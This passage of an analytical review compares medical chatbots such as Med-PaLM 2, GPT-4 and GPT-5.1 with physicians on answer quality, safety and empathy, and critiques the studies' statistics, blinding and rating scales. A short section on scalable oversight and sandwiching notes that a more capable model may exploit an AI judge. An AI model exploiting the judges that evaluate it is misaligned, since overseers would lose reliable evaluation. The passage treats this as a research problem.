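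None of the 12 differences between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians was statistically significant. The largest favoured the physicians. Raters found no inaccurate or irrelevant content in 97.1% of the physicians' answers, compared with 90.0% of the ratings for Med-PaLM 2. The p-value was 0.076, which means that if the source of an answer made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7.6% of the time.

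A small sample can hide a real difference, but it doesn't explain why the two sets of scores were so close. The physicians were 0.4 percentage points ahead on medical consensus. With 1,066 questions, the researchers would have measured that gap more precisely, but they would have had no reason to expect a large lead for Med-PaLM 2.

The rating scale is a better explanation. Two answers that agree with medical consensus both get the top rating, even if one explains the consensus much better. Nearly all the answers reached the top category on most axes, so there was little room for one source to beat the other. In a later comparison on these 140 questions, Singhal and colleagues found that physicians gave Med-PaLM 2, GPT-4 and even GPT-3.5 similar ratings on most axes, although they rated Med-PaLM 2 as significantly safer. The ratings were this close even though GPT-3.5 had scored 60.2% on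 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and Med-PaLM 2 had scored up to 86.5%.

Med-PaLM 2 and the first Med-PaLM did differ in their separate scores on 240 adversarial questions, which the team wrote to draw out harmful or biased answers on subjects such as suicide, drug use, medical misinformation and racial disparities in health. Physicians found that 76.9% of Med-PaLM 2's answers agreed with medical consensus, against 58.5% of its predecessor's. The results include no physicians' answers to these questions, so they don't show whether Med-PaLM 2 would have matched physicians on them.

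A side-by-side comparison is more sensitive for another reason. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is made up like this:

score = quality + w × style + leniency + noise

Here w is how much the rater cares about style, and leniency is how generous the rater is in general. When the same rater compares two answers, leniency is the same for both and cancels out:

difference = quality gap + w × style gap + noise

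Singhal and colleagues gave as one reason for comparing answers in pairs that it reduces variation between raters, which makes small differences in quality easier to see. But differences in style remain. If one source's answers are slightly more polished on almost every question, even a mild preference for polish can decide a large share of the pairs in which the medical content is equally good. An advantage counts the same in the Bradley–Terry formula whether it comes from better medical content or better writing.

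When raters judged answers separately, they considered 97.1% of the physicians' answers unlikely to cause harm. When they compared physicians' answers with Med-PaLM 2's in pairs, they judged the physician's answer more likely to cause harm in 44.5% of cases. These results are compatible because one of two very safe answers can still be slightly less safe. A reader who saw only the second figure could easily think that physicians had written hundreds of dangerous answers.

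### How much longer Med-PaLM 2's answers were

On the 140 questions, the median answer was 794 characters long for Med-PaLM 2 and 337.5 for the physicians, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. The longest physician answer, at 615 characters, was shorter than most of Med-PaLM 2's. The difference was larger on AskDocs, where ChatGPT wrote about four times as much as physicians, but a rater would still notice it here in most pairs.

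Singhal and colleagues cautioned that the extra length of Med-PaLM 2's answers may have helped its ratings, but they did not adjust the preference rates for length. They described a trade-off between leaving out important information and including unnecessary detail, and said that the best length depends on context that a single question may not provide.

The first Med-PaLM paper contains an earlier sign of this trade-off. Google made that model by adapting Flan-PaLM, a general model, to medical questions. Singhal and colleagues found that the adaptation reduced the share of answers with important omissions from 47.6% to 15.3%, but slightly raised the share with inappropriate or incorrect content, from 16.1% to 18.7%. They suggested that Med-PaLM had learned to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more chances for errors.

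The clinicians in that study did better on both counts. Raters found important omissions in 11.1% of their answers and inappropriate or incorrect content in 1.4%. Five laypeople judged the clinicians' answers helpful 91.1% of the time, against 80.3% for Med-PaLM. So a clinician's short answer could still score well, at least when raters judged it without a longer answer beside it.

### Twenty questions from hospital specialists

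For the pilot, Singhal and colleagues used questions that had come up during patient care. In 2017 and 2018, specialists at Stanford could send such questions to a consultation service, where a team analysed the records of similar patients and wrote a report. From 100 of these questions, the researchers removed those that depended on local information, such as how often Stanford ordered a test. Three clinicians who had no access to Med-PaLM 2 then chose 20 of the remaining 66.

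Specialists in the relevant field and generalist physicians wrote answers, again with references and no time limit. Med-PaLM 2 used Google search in a procedure the researchers called chain of retrieval. The model drafted an answer, split it into separate claims and wrote search queries to check them. It then summarised the studies and websites it found, and wrote a new answer from the summaries. The researchers left the draft out of the last step because they had found that it anchored the model to its first attempt.

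Eleven generalists and one specialist ranked the three answers to each question by usefulness, without knowing who or what had written them. The instructions called every answer a "model response", which may have led some raters to think that physicians had written none of them.

Specialist raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to generalists' answers 65% of the time, while generalist raters were about evenly split. Both groups of raters preferred specialists' answers to Med-PaLM 2's about 60% of the time.

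With one specialist per question, 65% means 13 choices out of 20. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%, so specialists could slightly prefer the generalists' answers or strongly prefer Med-PaLM 2's. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time.

The evidence that specialists preferred other specialists' answers is even weaker. If the preference was exactly 60%, it came from 12 of 20 choices, with an interval of about 36% to 81%. The generalists made 220 rankings, but these also covered only 20 questions, with 11 rankings each. If ρ is 0.3, the 220 rankings are equivalent to 55 independent ones, and the interval around 60% is about 47% to 73%.

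The researchers also asked each rater whether any part of an answer was so incorrect that it could harm a patient. For the generalists, they counted an answer as harmless if more than 80% of raters (at least nine of 11) agreed that it was.

| Source of the answers | Harmless according to the specialist | Harmless according to at least nine of 11 generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
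| Generalists | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Specialists | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Singhal and colleagues concluded that the three sources did not differ substantially, and wrote in the abstract that raters had found Med-PaLM 2 as safe as physicians. Twenty questions are too few to support the second claim. Specialists flagged three of Med-PaLM 2's answers and one of the generalists'. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the true difference could also be larger. Three out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%.

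The harm ratings also don't follow the rankings. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the generalists' but flagged more of them as harmful. Generalists liked the specialists' answers best, but those answers missed the generalists' safety threshold most often. Perhaps specialists gave more definite recommendations, which are more useful when right but more worrying to a reader who isn't sure.

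Physicians may not agree on what counts as harmful either. Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs*, gave those two models 66 questions from the same Stanford service and asked 12 physicians almost the same question about harm. No answer was judged harmful by a majority of the physicians, but 22 were judged harmful by at least one. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. This measure tends to be low when nearly everyone answers "no", so the figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, but it doesn't suggest that the physicians shared a standard.

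Dash and colleagues also showed the physicians the findings from the service's reports. On 13 of the 66 questions, a majority thought that GPT-4's answer matched the findings and would lead to the same action. A majority thought the same of GPT-3.5's answer on eight. The reports drew on one hospital's records and could be wrong. Still, the physicians considered most answers safe but did not find that most matched the reports. The raters in the Med-PaLM 2 pilot had only the question and the three answers, so they could have ranked a plausible answer first even if the hospital's data contradicted it.

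### When the model is about as good as its raters

Singhal and colleagues concluded from the pilot that progress will require highly specialised raters. Generalists couldn't separate Med-PaLM 2's answers from those of other generalists, but specialists could.

The pilot is weak evidence for this. The two groups of raters differ by three choices, because the specialists' count was 13 out of 20 and an even split would have been 10. Generalists also preferred the specialists' answers to Med-PaLM 2's about as often as the specialists did, so they could recognise better answers in at least one comparison. Nobody checked whether the specialists' choices were more accurate than the generalists'.

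The argument is still plausible without the pilot. Raters can only penalise errors they notice. A family doctor may accept a confident paragraph about a rare eye disease, while an ophthalmologist would spot an outdated treatment in it. If most of a model's remaining errors are of this kind, generalists will rate its answers as equal to physicians' answers, while specialists can still see the difference.

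*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), a study of bias in language models' medical answers also published in *Nature Medicine*, recommends raters with varied backgrounds as well as varied expertise, because narrower evaluations can miss biases. For example, a cardiologist may know the right drug but not notice that an answer assumes the patient can afford it.

Models newer than Med-PaLM 2, which dates from 2023, have made the problem more pressing. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists randomised trials and physician-judged evaluations in which newer models matched or outperformed clinicians on selected diagnosis and management tasks. Most of these studies used simulated cases, so they don't establish how safe or effective the models are with real patients, but they make it harder to assume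 that a more qualified rater will always be available. Specialists are also scarce and expensive, which Singhal and colleagues gave as one reason for developing such models.

Their other proposal was scalable oversight, in which researchers try to help an ordinary judge do better rather than find a better judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to do this, such as having two models argue for opposing answers or having one model criticise another's work.

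To test such methods, Bowman and colleagues recommend a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. In one of their examples, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

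Their first experiment used difficult multiple-choice questions. Participants could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes, and had to decide what to believe. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. This is encouraging, but the researchers could mark the answers without experts because multiple-choice questions have known answers. A long answer about a patient's treatment is harder to mark.

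The Stanford pilot already had the three levels that sandwiching needs (generalists, a model and specialists), but it had no method to test. Researchers could give generalists a second model that checks each claim against the literature, then see whether the generalists' rankings move closer to those of several specialists.

Sandwiching works only while some experts are better than the model. Once none are, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), it is hard even to verify that an oversight method has worked, because people struggle to evaluate the tasks they need it for. Using another language model as the judge doesn't solve this problem, since that model may have hidden biases or a more capable model may exploit it.

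## Comparisons in single specialties, including those physicians win

Researchers have also compared chatbots with physicians in single specialties. Some of these studies used newer models, harder questions, or physicians' answers that took far more work than a forum reply. The results range from a clear lead for GPT-5.1 in diabetes care to losses for ChatGPT in almost every comparison in a study of drug queries.

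### GPT-5.1 against diabetes specialists

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, compared a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with six senior diabetes clinicians at British hospitals. The questions were about continuous glucose monitoring, in which a wearable sensor records glucose day and night. Patients often struggle to understand the highs and lows, and appointments leave little time to explain them.

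The researchers took 12 anonymised glucose records from public datasets and invented a patient for each, with a treatment, habits and worries. Each clinician answered 12 questions on each of two cases, and the chatbot answered the same 144 questions. Some questions were about interpreting the glucose record, and others were about food, medication, fear, motivation or the device. The clinicians and the chatbot both had the patient's description, summary statistics and graphs. For each question, the software also searched a collection of guidelines and patient leaflets and added the two closest passages to the chatbot's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

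The same six clinicians then rated the answers, but never their own. Three of them scored each answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on six criteria, for 864 ratings in all. The chatbot's mean score was 4.37 and the clinicians' was 3.58. The chatbot also scored higher than each of the six clinicians on that clinician's own questions, so one clinician's weak answers don't explain the result.

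The chatbot's lead was 1.06 points for empathy and 0.99 for actionability (clear and feasible next steps), but only 0.56 for clinical accuracy and 0.50 for adherence to guidelines. The overall score is an unweighted average of these four criteria plus clarity and personalization. Averaging only accuracy and adherence to guidelines would have reduced the chatbot's lead from 0.78 points to about 0.53, which is still substantial on a five-point scale.

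The accuracy scores are hard to interpret because the raters barely agreed on them. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers. The ICC was 0.087 for a single rater's accuracy scores, so more than 90% of the variation came from the raters or from chance. Averaging three raters' scores raised it only to 0.223.

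Random disagreement mostly cancels out over 432 ratings on each side, so it doesn't create a gap between two sources. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap runs from 0.46 to 0.66. But the scores are a poor guide to whether any particular answer was accurate, and they don't rule out a bias that the raters shared. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 across all the answers, but 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians'. The raters agreed much more that the chatbot's answers were better than they did on which clinicians' answers were best. That could happen if the chatbot's answers were better almost every time, or if the raters were rewarding a feature that all the chatbot's answers shared, such as a tidy structure.

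The definition of accuracy may also have helped the chatbot. It included using figures from the glucose record, so a short, correct answer that quoted no figures could lose points. The chatbot's answers were nearly three times as long on average, but its lead remained when the researchers adjusted for word count.

Raters identified the source correctly in 697 of the 864 ratings (80.7%), were wrong in 100 and unsure in 67. One rater did no better than chance. The other five were right at least 82% of the time when they guessed.

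The chatbot's instructions also matched the scoring more closely than the clinicians' did. In its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, the researchers told it to act as a diabetes specialist and to be clear, empathetic and non-judgmental. A diabetologist reviewed sample answers for tone while the researchers refined the prompt. The researchers asked the clinicians to use plain English and to write as they would to a patient in routine practice, where a busy specialist may not express much sympathy. This could explain part of the empathy gap. It less convincingly explains the chatbot's 1.01-point lead on questions about interpreting glucose records, its largest lead on any type of question.

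Raters flagged safety concerns about equally often for the chatbot (43 of 432 ratings) and the clinicians (45 of 432), including three major concerns for each. But explaining a flag was optional, and 20 of the 23 explanations concerned the chatbot. Thirteen of these were about whether the patient met the National Health Service's weight criteria for GLP-1 drugs, a class of medicines for diabetes and weight loss. A British specialist would probably know that a medically reasonable drug may still be unavailable to the person asking.

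### Drug queries in a German hospital

ChatGPT did far worse in Hannover, where Krichevsky and colleagues tested it on queries that hospital staff had sent to a drug information service. The three evaluators were doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience, the last a specialist in clinical pharmacology. They preferred the service's reply in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, or 97% to 100%. Each evaluator's median quality score was 5 out of 5 for the service's replies and 2 for ChatGPT's.

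The model was GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT between May and September 2023. The researchers pasted in each query in the original German, without explaining its medical abbreviations or telling the model what role to play. Some queries didn't contain a clear question. GPT-3.5 had only this text and whatever it had learned in training. The researchers estimated that the service's staff typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on a reply.

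The specialist found factual errors in 55.7% of ChatGPT's answers and 17.1% of the service's. The other two evaluators found fewer errors in both sets of answers, but they also found several times as many in ChatGPT's as in the service's. The evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error, which raised the service's error rates. For example, one of the three most serious errors in the service's answers was not mentioning the bleeding risk from combining aspirin with tinzaparin, a drug that prevents clots.

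ChatGPT's worst errors were about what drugs are for. It described tazobactam, which doctors combine with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Taking insulin for pain could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

The evaluators were coauthors and recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers, so Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledged that a dislike of AI advice might have influenced them. Such a bias could have affected close calls, but an unbiased evaluator would also mark down an answer that calls insulin a painkiller. The evaluators agreed closely on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.943), but much less on which answers contained errors (0.486).

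A study of a similar service in Denmark found nearly the opposite. Krichevsky and colleagues report that Helgestad and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators to compare physicians' replies to 49 queries from clinicians with answers from two versions of ChatGPT. The evaluators considered GPT-3.5's answer at least as good as the physician's for 80% of the queries, and GPT-4's for 98%. These evaluators knew which answers came from ChatGPT and were not independent of the study, so the figures may be too favourable to ChatGPT. However, only a very strong bias would explain the whole difference between Denmark and Hannover. The Danish queries may also have been easier, or the physicians' replies less thorough.

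### Messages from cancer patients

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, used 4,257 records of real text consultations supplied by 17 oncologists in China. The researchers classed 2,364 as patient education, such as explaining a symptom or a scan, and 1,893 as medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment. In May and June 2024, they gave GPT-4 each patient's side of the exchange. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then judged GPT-4's answers and the doctors' answers.

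The chatbot and the physicians differed little on education. The oncologists considered 97.3% of the chatbot's answers fully complete, against 93.6% of the physicians', and the patients found the two about equally trustworthy. On decisions, the patients rated 93.3% of the physicians' answers as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with only 50.7% of the chatbot's.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was also less accurate on decisions, but the oncologists' ratings give little support for a particular weakness there. The oncologists rated 98.0% of the physicians' answers on decisions fully accurate, compared with 96.9% of the chatbot's. The gap was wider on education, where the figures were 95.1% and 92.4%. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for decisions and one of 0.39 for education, but a chi-square test on the published counts gives almost the reverse, about 0.09 for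 decisions and 0.001 for education. So the evidence that physicians did better on decisions in particular comes mainly from the patients.

The oncologists and patients also disagreed about empathy. On decisions, the oncologists rated 47% of the chatbot's answers "great" or "excellent" for empathy, against 30% of the physicians'. The patients gave these ratings to 17% of the chatbot's answers and 70% of the physicians'. Bai and colleagues suggested that patients had trouble finding the important information in the chatbot's long answers. Patients may also have wanted someone to commit to a plan, and seen a list of considerations as a refusal to help. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Each patient also judged two answers for each of about 426 records, which probably made long answers tiring to read.

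The physicians often knew more than the chatbot because patients who had seen them before tended to leave out treatment history the doctor already had. If such a patient wrote only about nausea, the doctor could connect it to last week's chemotherapy, while the chatbot, which couldn't ask follow-up questions, might suggest a change of diet. To avoid revealing which answers came from the chatbot, the researchers also deleted its disclaimers and its advice to consult a professional, which can be the most important part of an answer to a cancer patient.

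### Inflammatory bowel disease

The human answers in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* came from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, which had reached its ninth printing. Eight specialists led the writing, and 55 other practitioners and five patients contributed. In September 2023, the researchers gave the book's 263 questions to GPT-3.5. Three specialists and three patients then chose between its answers and the book's.

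Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of the 1,578 choices (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 50.9%). Mean quality scores were almost identical, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the book. All six evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer on 12 questions and the book's on 17. ChatGPT's answers were rated clearly more complete, but the book did better on a group of 20 questions, mostly about psychological difficulties, for which patients had helped write the answers. People who have lived with the disease may know things about coping with it that doctors and chatbots would leave out.

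The overall result was even, but on accuracy the specialists favoured the book and the patients favoured ChatGPT. The researchers thought that patients might lack the knowledge to notice errors in a confident answer. That is plausible, since the model once mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes and maintained its answer when questioned. But the specialists may also have favoured the book because they already knew it. Patients could take part only if they hadn't read it, and the requirements for specialists included no such condition.

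The researchers also helped ChatGPT by asking all the questions in one continuous conversation, to give it context, and by adding up to three prompts when it misread a term. For example, doctors who treat this disease often use the general Chinese word for "hormone" to mean steroid drugs. A patient who didn't know this might not have corrected the model.

De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *When AI speaks like a specialist*, tested GPT-4 on 25 common questions about the same disease, telling it to answer as a specialist would. Twelve gastroenterologists gave its answers a mean score of 4.28, against 4.05 for answers by two specialists. These scores do not clearly show progress from GPT-3.5, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its breakdown by criterion shows ties on accuracy, comprehensibility and actionability and a lead for the specialists on reliability, which cannot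 average out to a lead for GPT-4. The two specialists were also a much weaker baseline than a book that dozens of people had worked on.

### Other recent blinded comparisons

Fujiki and colleagues reported one of the largest preferences for a chatbot in a 2026 paper. Their chatbot used GPT-4 and a guideline on cardiac amyloidosis. Three cardiologists preferred its answers to other cardiologists' answers 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than the non-specialist evaluators did. The three cardiologists gave the chatbot's answers a median accuracy score of 4 and the other cardiologists' answers a median of 3. However, the questions were general and mostly covered by the guideline. When the researchers later asked about two newer drugs, the chatbot named the wrong clinical trial for one and gave outdated information about the other's approval.

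In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026), chatbots' answers to general questions about weight-loss surgery also scored higher than experts' for accuracy and completeness, and fewer were misleading or potentially harmful. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that they expected chatbots to answer correctly.

Results were closer when the human and chatbot answers had a similar format. In the blinded part of *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, five physicians submitted 25 dilemmas about their own patients. For each dilemma, they received four literature reviews of similar layout, length and style, one written by a trained researcher and the others by GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. The median score was 4 out of 5 for both humans and models, but the physicians rated the human reviews higher for reliability, clarity and new information. These differences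 are uncertain because there were only 25 human reviews. The researchers who wrote them were also not the physicians' medical colleagues.

In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025), patients judged texts about their own care, which is rare. At an emergency eye clinic in Croatia, 129 patients read their doctor's discharge note and a version GPT-5 wrote from the same diagnosis, treatment and follow-up plan. The researchers put both into one template and aimed for 130 to 150 words in each. Of the patients, 36.4% preferred the doctor's text, 33.3% preferred GPT-5's, and the rest had no preference. Patients rated the doctors' texts higher for empathy, 4.30 to 3.97, although the prompt had asked GPT-5 to be warm.

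GPT-5 took its medical content from the doctor, so this study shows how patients react to its writing, not whether it would have chosen the right treatment. The study still makes the diabetes result harder to generalise, because a newer model instructed to sound kind did not seem kinder.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) compares general cardiologists' assessments of 107 difficult cases with and without help from AMIE, a medical model from Google. Subspecialists who didn't know which was which preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. The cardiologists could correct or ignore AMIE's suggestions, so the result doesn't measure how AMIE would have done alone.

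| Study | Task | Model | Baseline | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Questions about glucose records | GPT-5.1 with retrieval (2025) | Six senior diabetes clinicians | The same six, excluding their own answers | Chatbot ahead, 4.37 to 3.58 |
| Fujiki and colleagues | General questions about cardiac amyloidosis | GPT-4 with a guideline (2023 version) | Five cardiologists | Ten non-specialists and three cardiologists | 81.1% and 83.6% for the chatbot |
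| De Cristofaro and colleagues | Common questions about bowel disease | GPT-4 | Two specialists | 12 gastroenterologists | Chatbot ahead, 4.28 to 4.05 (inconsistent data) |
| *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* | General questions about bowel disease | GPT-3.5 (2023) | A specialist book | Three specialists and three patients | 48.4% for the chatbot |
| Samardzic and colleagues | Discharge notes for eye patients | GPT-5 (2025) | The treating doctors | 129 patients | 36.4% for the doctor, 33.3% for GPT-5 |
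| *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* | Dilemmas about individual patients | GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence | Trained researchers | Five physicians | Equal medians |
| Bai and colleagues | Messages from cancer patients | GPT-4 (2024) | The oncologists' real replies | Three oncologists and 20 patients | Close on education; patients favoured physicians on decisions |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Hospital drug queries | GPT-3.5 (2023) | A drug service's approved replies | Three physicians | 97% to 100% for the physicians |
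| *A large language model for complex cardiology care* | Complex cardiology cases | AMIE assisting cardiologists | Cardiologists alone | Subspecialists | 46.7% for assisted, 32.7% for unassisted |

### When raters can tell which answer is the chatbot's

Blinding failed in both the diabetes study and the Hannover study, yet the chatbot won one and lost the other. Recognising a chatbot's answer therefore doesn't always bias raters the same way, but it may still strengthen their existing expectations. A doctor who thinks chatbots invent facts may be more suspicious of an answer they recognise as a chatbot's, while one who has worked on a chatbot may hope that it does well. In Guo and colleagues' study, several coauthors wrote or rated answers.

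In the study by De Cristofaro and colleagues, raters had to say which of two answers came from ChatGPT, and they identified only 98 of 300 correctly (33%). Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the low rate suggests that the raters noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, although it looks like much better blinding and the researchers took it to mean that the two kinds of answer were very similar. Perhaps the raters assumed that the better answer must be the specialist's. If so, that assumption could have raised ChatGPT's scores.

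This also makes the effect of failed blinding hard to measure afterwards. Researchers could compare the scores of raters who guessed the source correctly with those of raters who guessed wrong, but the guess may depend on how good the answer seemed. Samardzic and colleagues put both answers into the same format, which addresses the problem before rating begins, although wording can still reveal the source.

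### Why the results differ

Three studies used versions of GPT-3.5, so differences between model generations can't explain their very different results. GPT-3.5 won 78.6% of choices against AskDocs volunteers, 48.4% against the bowel disease book and three out of 210, or 1.4%, against the Hannover service. The physicians' effort could explain the gap, because the volunteers often wrote a sentence or two, while several people had worked on the book's answers and on the service's replies. But the languages and questions also differed, and GPT-3.5 was probably weaker in German than in English.

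Effort alone doesn't explain the results with later models. Fujiki and colleagues' cardiologists could consult guidelines and papers, but evaluators still chose the chatbot's answers more than 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues gave their clinicians no time limit and suggested 150 to 250 words per answer, but the clinicians averaged 73. They may have thought that was enough, or they may have been tired of writing, since each had 24 questions to answer. A panel of specialists who discussed and revised each answer, as the Hannover service does, would be a harder test for a current model.

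The best evidence that newer models do better comes from Denmark, where GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 with the same queries. A model's mistaking insulin for a painkiller is also weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 would perform. The Hannover result is good evidence about GPT-3.5 in 2023, but it doesn't show how well chatbots do in pharmacology now. Krichevsky and colleagues called for tests of newer models. However, GPT-5 only matched the doctors in the Croatian clinic, where both texts had the same medical content, which left less for a better model to improve.

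Another possible explanation is that chatbots are good at general information and poor at decisions about individuals. The Hannover queries fit this, since 97% concerned a particular patient, and so do the cancer patients' ratings. The diabetes study doesn't fit as well. Its questions concerned individual glucose records, and the chatbot led by the most on interpreting them and on medication, and by the least on long-term goals and motivation. But the chatbot had instructions not to recommend starting a drug or changing a dose, so it could explain a patient's situation without making the most difficult decisions.

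The results may depend on how much of the relevant information reaches the model. Guo and colleagues put it all in the prompt, while Bai and colleagues' chatbot had only what patients wrote. If missing history was the problem there, the chatbot should have done better with new patients, whose messages usually included their history, than with existing ones. This remains untested because Bai and colleagues' published results don't separate the two groups. Missing records can't explain every error, because GPT-3.5 didn't know what Actrapid is, and knowing that doesn't require a patient's chart.

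*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers hospital pilots in which models drafted replies to real messages. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent, even though raters in other studies had often judged such drafts to be as good as clinicians' replies or better. Clinicians are responsible for the replies and have reasons to edit even a good draft, such as adding a detail from the last visit, so these figures don't show that the drafts were bad. But they do suggest that a hospital can learn little from a favourable rating about whether its clinicians would send the draft unedited.

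The type of evaluator clearly affects the ratings, but not consistently. Patients with bowel disease rated ChatGPT's accuracy higher than specialists did, while cancer patients rated its empathy much lower than oncologists did. Fujiki and colleagues' three cardiologists preferred the chatbot's answers to those of other cardiologists. They did so at individual rates between 83.1% and 84.5%, a much narrower range than among the non-specialists.

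## Experiments and text analysis on tone and empathy

The oncologists and cancer patients who disagreed about GPT-4's empathy had read the same answers. An empathy rating measures how a reader reacts to the words of an answer, not what the author felt or whether the person who asked was less afraid afterwards. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Someone reading a written answer can judge only the communication.

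Most researchers use a single question to ask how empathetic a response seems, and their questions differ. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, one asked how "empathetic or friendly" a response was, while another asked raters to consider respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection together. Only one study used a validated questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which has ten items about things like listening and understanding.

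### The size of the empathy gap

To combine studies that used different scales, reviewers divide the difference between the average ratings of chatbot and human answers by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. If this standardised difference is 1 in the chatbot's favour and the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot answer will outscore a randomly chosen human one about 76% of the time.

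In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, published in July 2026, Richter, Buszello and colleagues reviewed ten studies but pooled only four, finding a difference of 1.02 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). I², the share of variation between the pooled results that chance doesn't explain, was 73%. They judged the studies moderate in quality overall but did not use a formal tool to assess risk of bias.

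The review also gives two different lists of the four studies behind its calculation, one with AskDocs and one with the bowel disease study instead. It mistakes the bowel disease study's quality scores for empathy scores. The figure of one standard deviation is therefore a rough guide at best.

The earlier review by Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies and found a similar difference of 0.87 (0.54 to 1.20). Six of the ten studies in the 2026 review are also in the earlier one, so the two results aren't independent. Howcroft and colleagues used a formal tool to assess the 15 studies they reviewed, and rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine and serious in six.

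Results varied widely between studies (I² = 97%), so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. They ranged from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists over GPT-3.5 to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4 over patient relations officers answering complaints. For GPT-4 alone, the average was 1.03, but the published variance implies that the result of another similar study could plausibly fall anywhere from about −0.1 to 2.1.

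The study that used the ten-question CARE questionnaire found the smallest lead for a chatbot, 0.15, compared with 1.91 for AskDocs. Perhaps a good general impression affects answers to specific questions less than it affects the answer to one vague question. But the CARE study also had different raters (people with multiple sclerosis) and different physicians (neurologists), so it can't show that single questions exaggerate the gap.

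### The same answers under different labels

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, published in December 2025, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall tested whether readers respond to the text or to what they believe about its author. They chose 65 of the 195 AskDocs questions at random, after excluding exchanges in which the reply asked for more information. Each of 1,454 online participants in the United States read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 on five scales. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who had actually written it.

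| Average rating | Chatbot's text, labelled chatbot | Chatbot's text, labelled physician | Physician's text, labelled chatbot | Physician's text, labelled physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Quality of information | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| Would like a doctor to respond this way | 3.45 | 3.86 | 2.60 | 2.79 |
| How good the answer was | 3.66 | 4.05 | 2.78 | 2.95 |

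This design separates reactions to a text from reactions to its stated author, which ordinary comparisons mix up. In the original AskDocs study, an evaluator who recognised ChatGPT's prose could have been reacting to the prose or to the thought of a machine writing it. Here, the same texts appear under both labels, so the wording can't explain a difference between labels, and what participants were told about the author can't explain a difference between texts with the same label.

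The text affected empathy ratings more than the label did. The chatbot's answers scored 0.97 points higher for empathy than the physicians' when both carried the chatbot label, and 1.07 points higher when both carried the physician label. The physician label added 0.35 points to the chatbot's text and 0.25 to the physicians'. Text and label did not interact significantly, and chatbot answers labeled as a physician's scored highest. The label had its largest effect on trust, where the physician label added 0.36 points and the chatbot's text added 0.82.

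When answers were correctly labeled as written by the chatbot or a physician, the chatbot still led by 0.72 points on both empathy and quality. Disclosure would therefore have reduced its advantage over these physicians but not eliminated it.

The effect of the label is less certain than the effect of the text. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and correctly named the stated author. That left 978 people in the physician-label group and 476 in the chatbot-label group. If the two groups started out equal, about 79% of the physician-label group and 38% of the chatbot-label group remained. Many people may have missed the chatbot label or refused to believe it, and those who remained could have had unusual views about chatbots. Within each group, similar numbers of the remaining people had read each text,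 with 246 and 230 under the chatbot label and 475 and 503 under the physician label.

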